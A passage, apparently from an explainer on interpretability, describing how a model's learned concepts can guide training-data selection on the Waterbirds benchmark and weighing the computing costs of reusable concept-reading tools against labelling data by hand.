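A model's concepts may also help developers make better use of data they already have. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selects a small training set from Waterbirds to cover a wide range of concepts. Counterexamples to the background shortcut made up 18.8% of the selected images, compared with less than 10% for rival selection methods. Random selection gave 52.3% worst-group accuracy. Random selection with the same mix of groups as the concept-based set gave 63.7%, which was still below the concept-based method. So the concepts helped beyond improving the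 balance of groups, though selecting images this way doesn't in itself require anyone to judge what the concepts mean.

Computing costs depend on how often a developer can reuse the tool. A developer can train an autoencoder or a text-translating tool once for a large model and then use it for many tasks, but group labels for one shortcut don't help with the next. A company that builds hundreds of classifiers on one language model could spread the cost of a reading tool over all of them. A hospital with a single X-ray classifier would probably find it cheaper to label a few hundred images.
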